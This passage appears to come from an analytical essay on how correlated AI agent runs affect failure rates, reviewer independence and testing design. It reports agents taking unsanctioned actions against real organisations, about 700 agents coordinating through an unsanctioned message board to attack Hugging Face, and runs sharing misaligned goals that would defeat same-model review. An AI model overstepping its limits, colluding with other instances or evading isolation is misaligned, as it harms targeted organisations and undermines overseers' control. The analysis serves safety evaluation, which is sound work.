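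A commenter on the same post doubts that a model could pick an objective at random and then pursue it competently, because a model that loses the information about what it was doing yesterday may pick a different goal today and achieve nothing. This is a good objection if nothing preserves the goal. But the agent's earlier output may be enough to preserve it until the run ends, and a new run could then pick a different one. The mixtures of orderings fitted to separate answers are compatible with this, but they don't show that a goal lasts through a run.

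The reply from the paper's side also argues that high variance is better than high bias, because the bad behaviour is less likely to be coherent across instances and over time. The part about instances has some force. If only a tenth of runs share the wrong goal, the engineer can have other runs check their work. With three independent reviewers from the same population, the chance that at least two share the goal is:

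3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 per cent

If every run shared the goal, reviewers from the same model would provide no protection. The analyst can therefore learn something useful about the population of runs from the variance, even though it doesn't show whether individual runs have goals. The calculation also requires the reviewers to be independent, which is harder to establish than the 10 per cent figure.

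### Ten failures on average

Suppose that the agent publishes without review in 0.1 per cent of runs, and that the company plans 10,000 runs. The expected number of failures is ten. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995 per cent

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a misleading notice on a website that every run reads, makes all the runs fail when it occurs, and that none fail otherwise. If the cause occurs with probability 0.1 per cent, each run still has a 0.1 per cent chance of failure, and the expected number of failures is still ten. But the chance of any failure is only 0.1 per cent.

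| How the runs fail | Expected failures | Chance of at least 1 | Chance of at least 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | 99.995% | practically zero |
| In batches of 100 that fail together | 10 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| All together | 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Whether independent failures or failures with a shared cause are worse depends on the type of harm. If a single failure would permanently expose a secret, independent failures are worse because at least one is almost certain. If the company can easily reverse ten unreviewed releases but not thousands at once, failures with a shared cause are worse.

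The correlation between runs doesn't have to be high to matter. If p is the chance of failure in each of n runs, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of the number of failures is:

√(n·p·(1 − p)·(1 + (n − 1)·ρ))

With independent runs, this is about 3.2. An average correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 32, and a correlation of 1 to about 316. Testing pairs of runs would rarely reveal a correlation as small as 0.01.

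Runs can be dependent even if the software makes every random draw independently, because their contexts may have something in common. Many runs may read the same web page, receive the same faulty instructions or find what an earlier run left behind. A model update can also change the policy for every run at once. To predict the number of failures, the engineer therefore needs to know which contexts tend to occur together, as well as the policy in each context.

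Whether failures are independent affects how she should test the agent. If they are, 1,000 runs have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. If they share a single cause, 1,000 runs on the same day with the same inputs amount to one observation, with a 0.1 per cent chance of showing a failure. She would learn more from fewer runs on each of many days, with different web pages and instructions.

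### Rates from two incidents in 2026

A rate per run can be hard to interpret. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of August 2026 described a cybersecurity test at the institute that involved 122 runs of seven models. In 10 of the runs (8.2 per cent), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

The rates varied widely between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
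|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The overall figure of 8.2 per cent depends on how many runs each model had, so it is not an estimate of any one model's policy.

The 122 runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left on the internet. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in total and reports that they came mainly from one sustained line of activity. The uncertainty about the rate is therefore larger than the 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent, which assumes independent draws from one population. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it says that it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

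The second incident involved many more agents. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

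So about 58 per cent of the agents that communicated took part. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If the total was 20,000, about 3.5 per cent took part, and if it was 50,000, about 1.4 per cent did. The 58 per cent figure is relevant to what agents do once they can communicate, while the lower figures are relevant to how many launched agents end up taking part.

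Neither rate gives the probability that such an attack will happen. The agents influenced each other, so the 700 participants are closer to one observation of a population than to 700 observations of a policy. Another batch of the same size might produce no attack if no agent finds a way to communicate, or a larger one if more agents do.

Influence between runs can greatly increase the number that join a harmful project. In a simple model, each run that joins leads R others to join, on average. If R is below 1, each run that starts on its own leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) participants, including itself, which is 2 if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the project can keep growing until no agents are left to recruit. Testing isolated runs measures how often a run starts such a project, but not R.

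A utility function could help predict R if runs join because they value the outcome, but an agent might also join because it treats any message in its context as an instruction. The engineer can test this in a closed environment by leaving a message that asks for help publishing unreviewed code. In a randomly chosen half of the runs, publishing the code would also complete the agent's own task. If the agent joins more often in those runs, its goals are probably part of the explanation. If it joins equally often in both halves, she should first try preventing it from treating other runs' messages as instructions.
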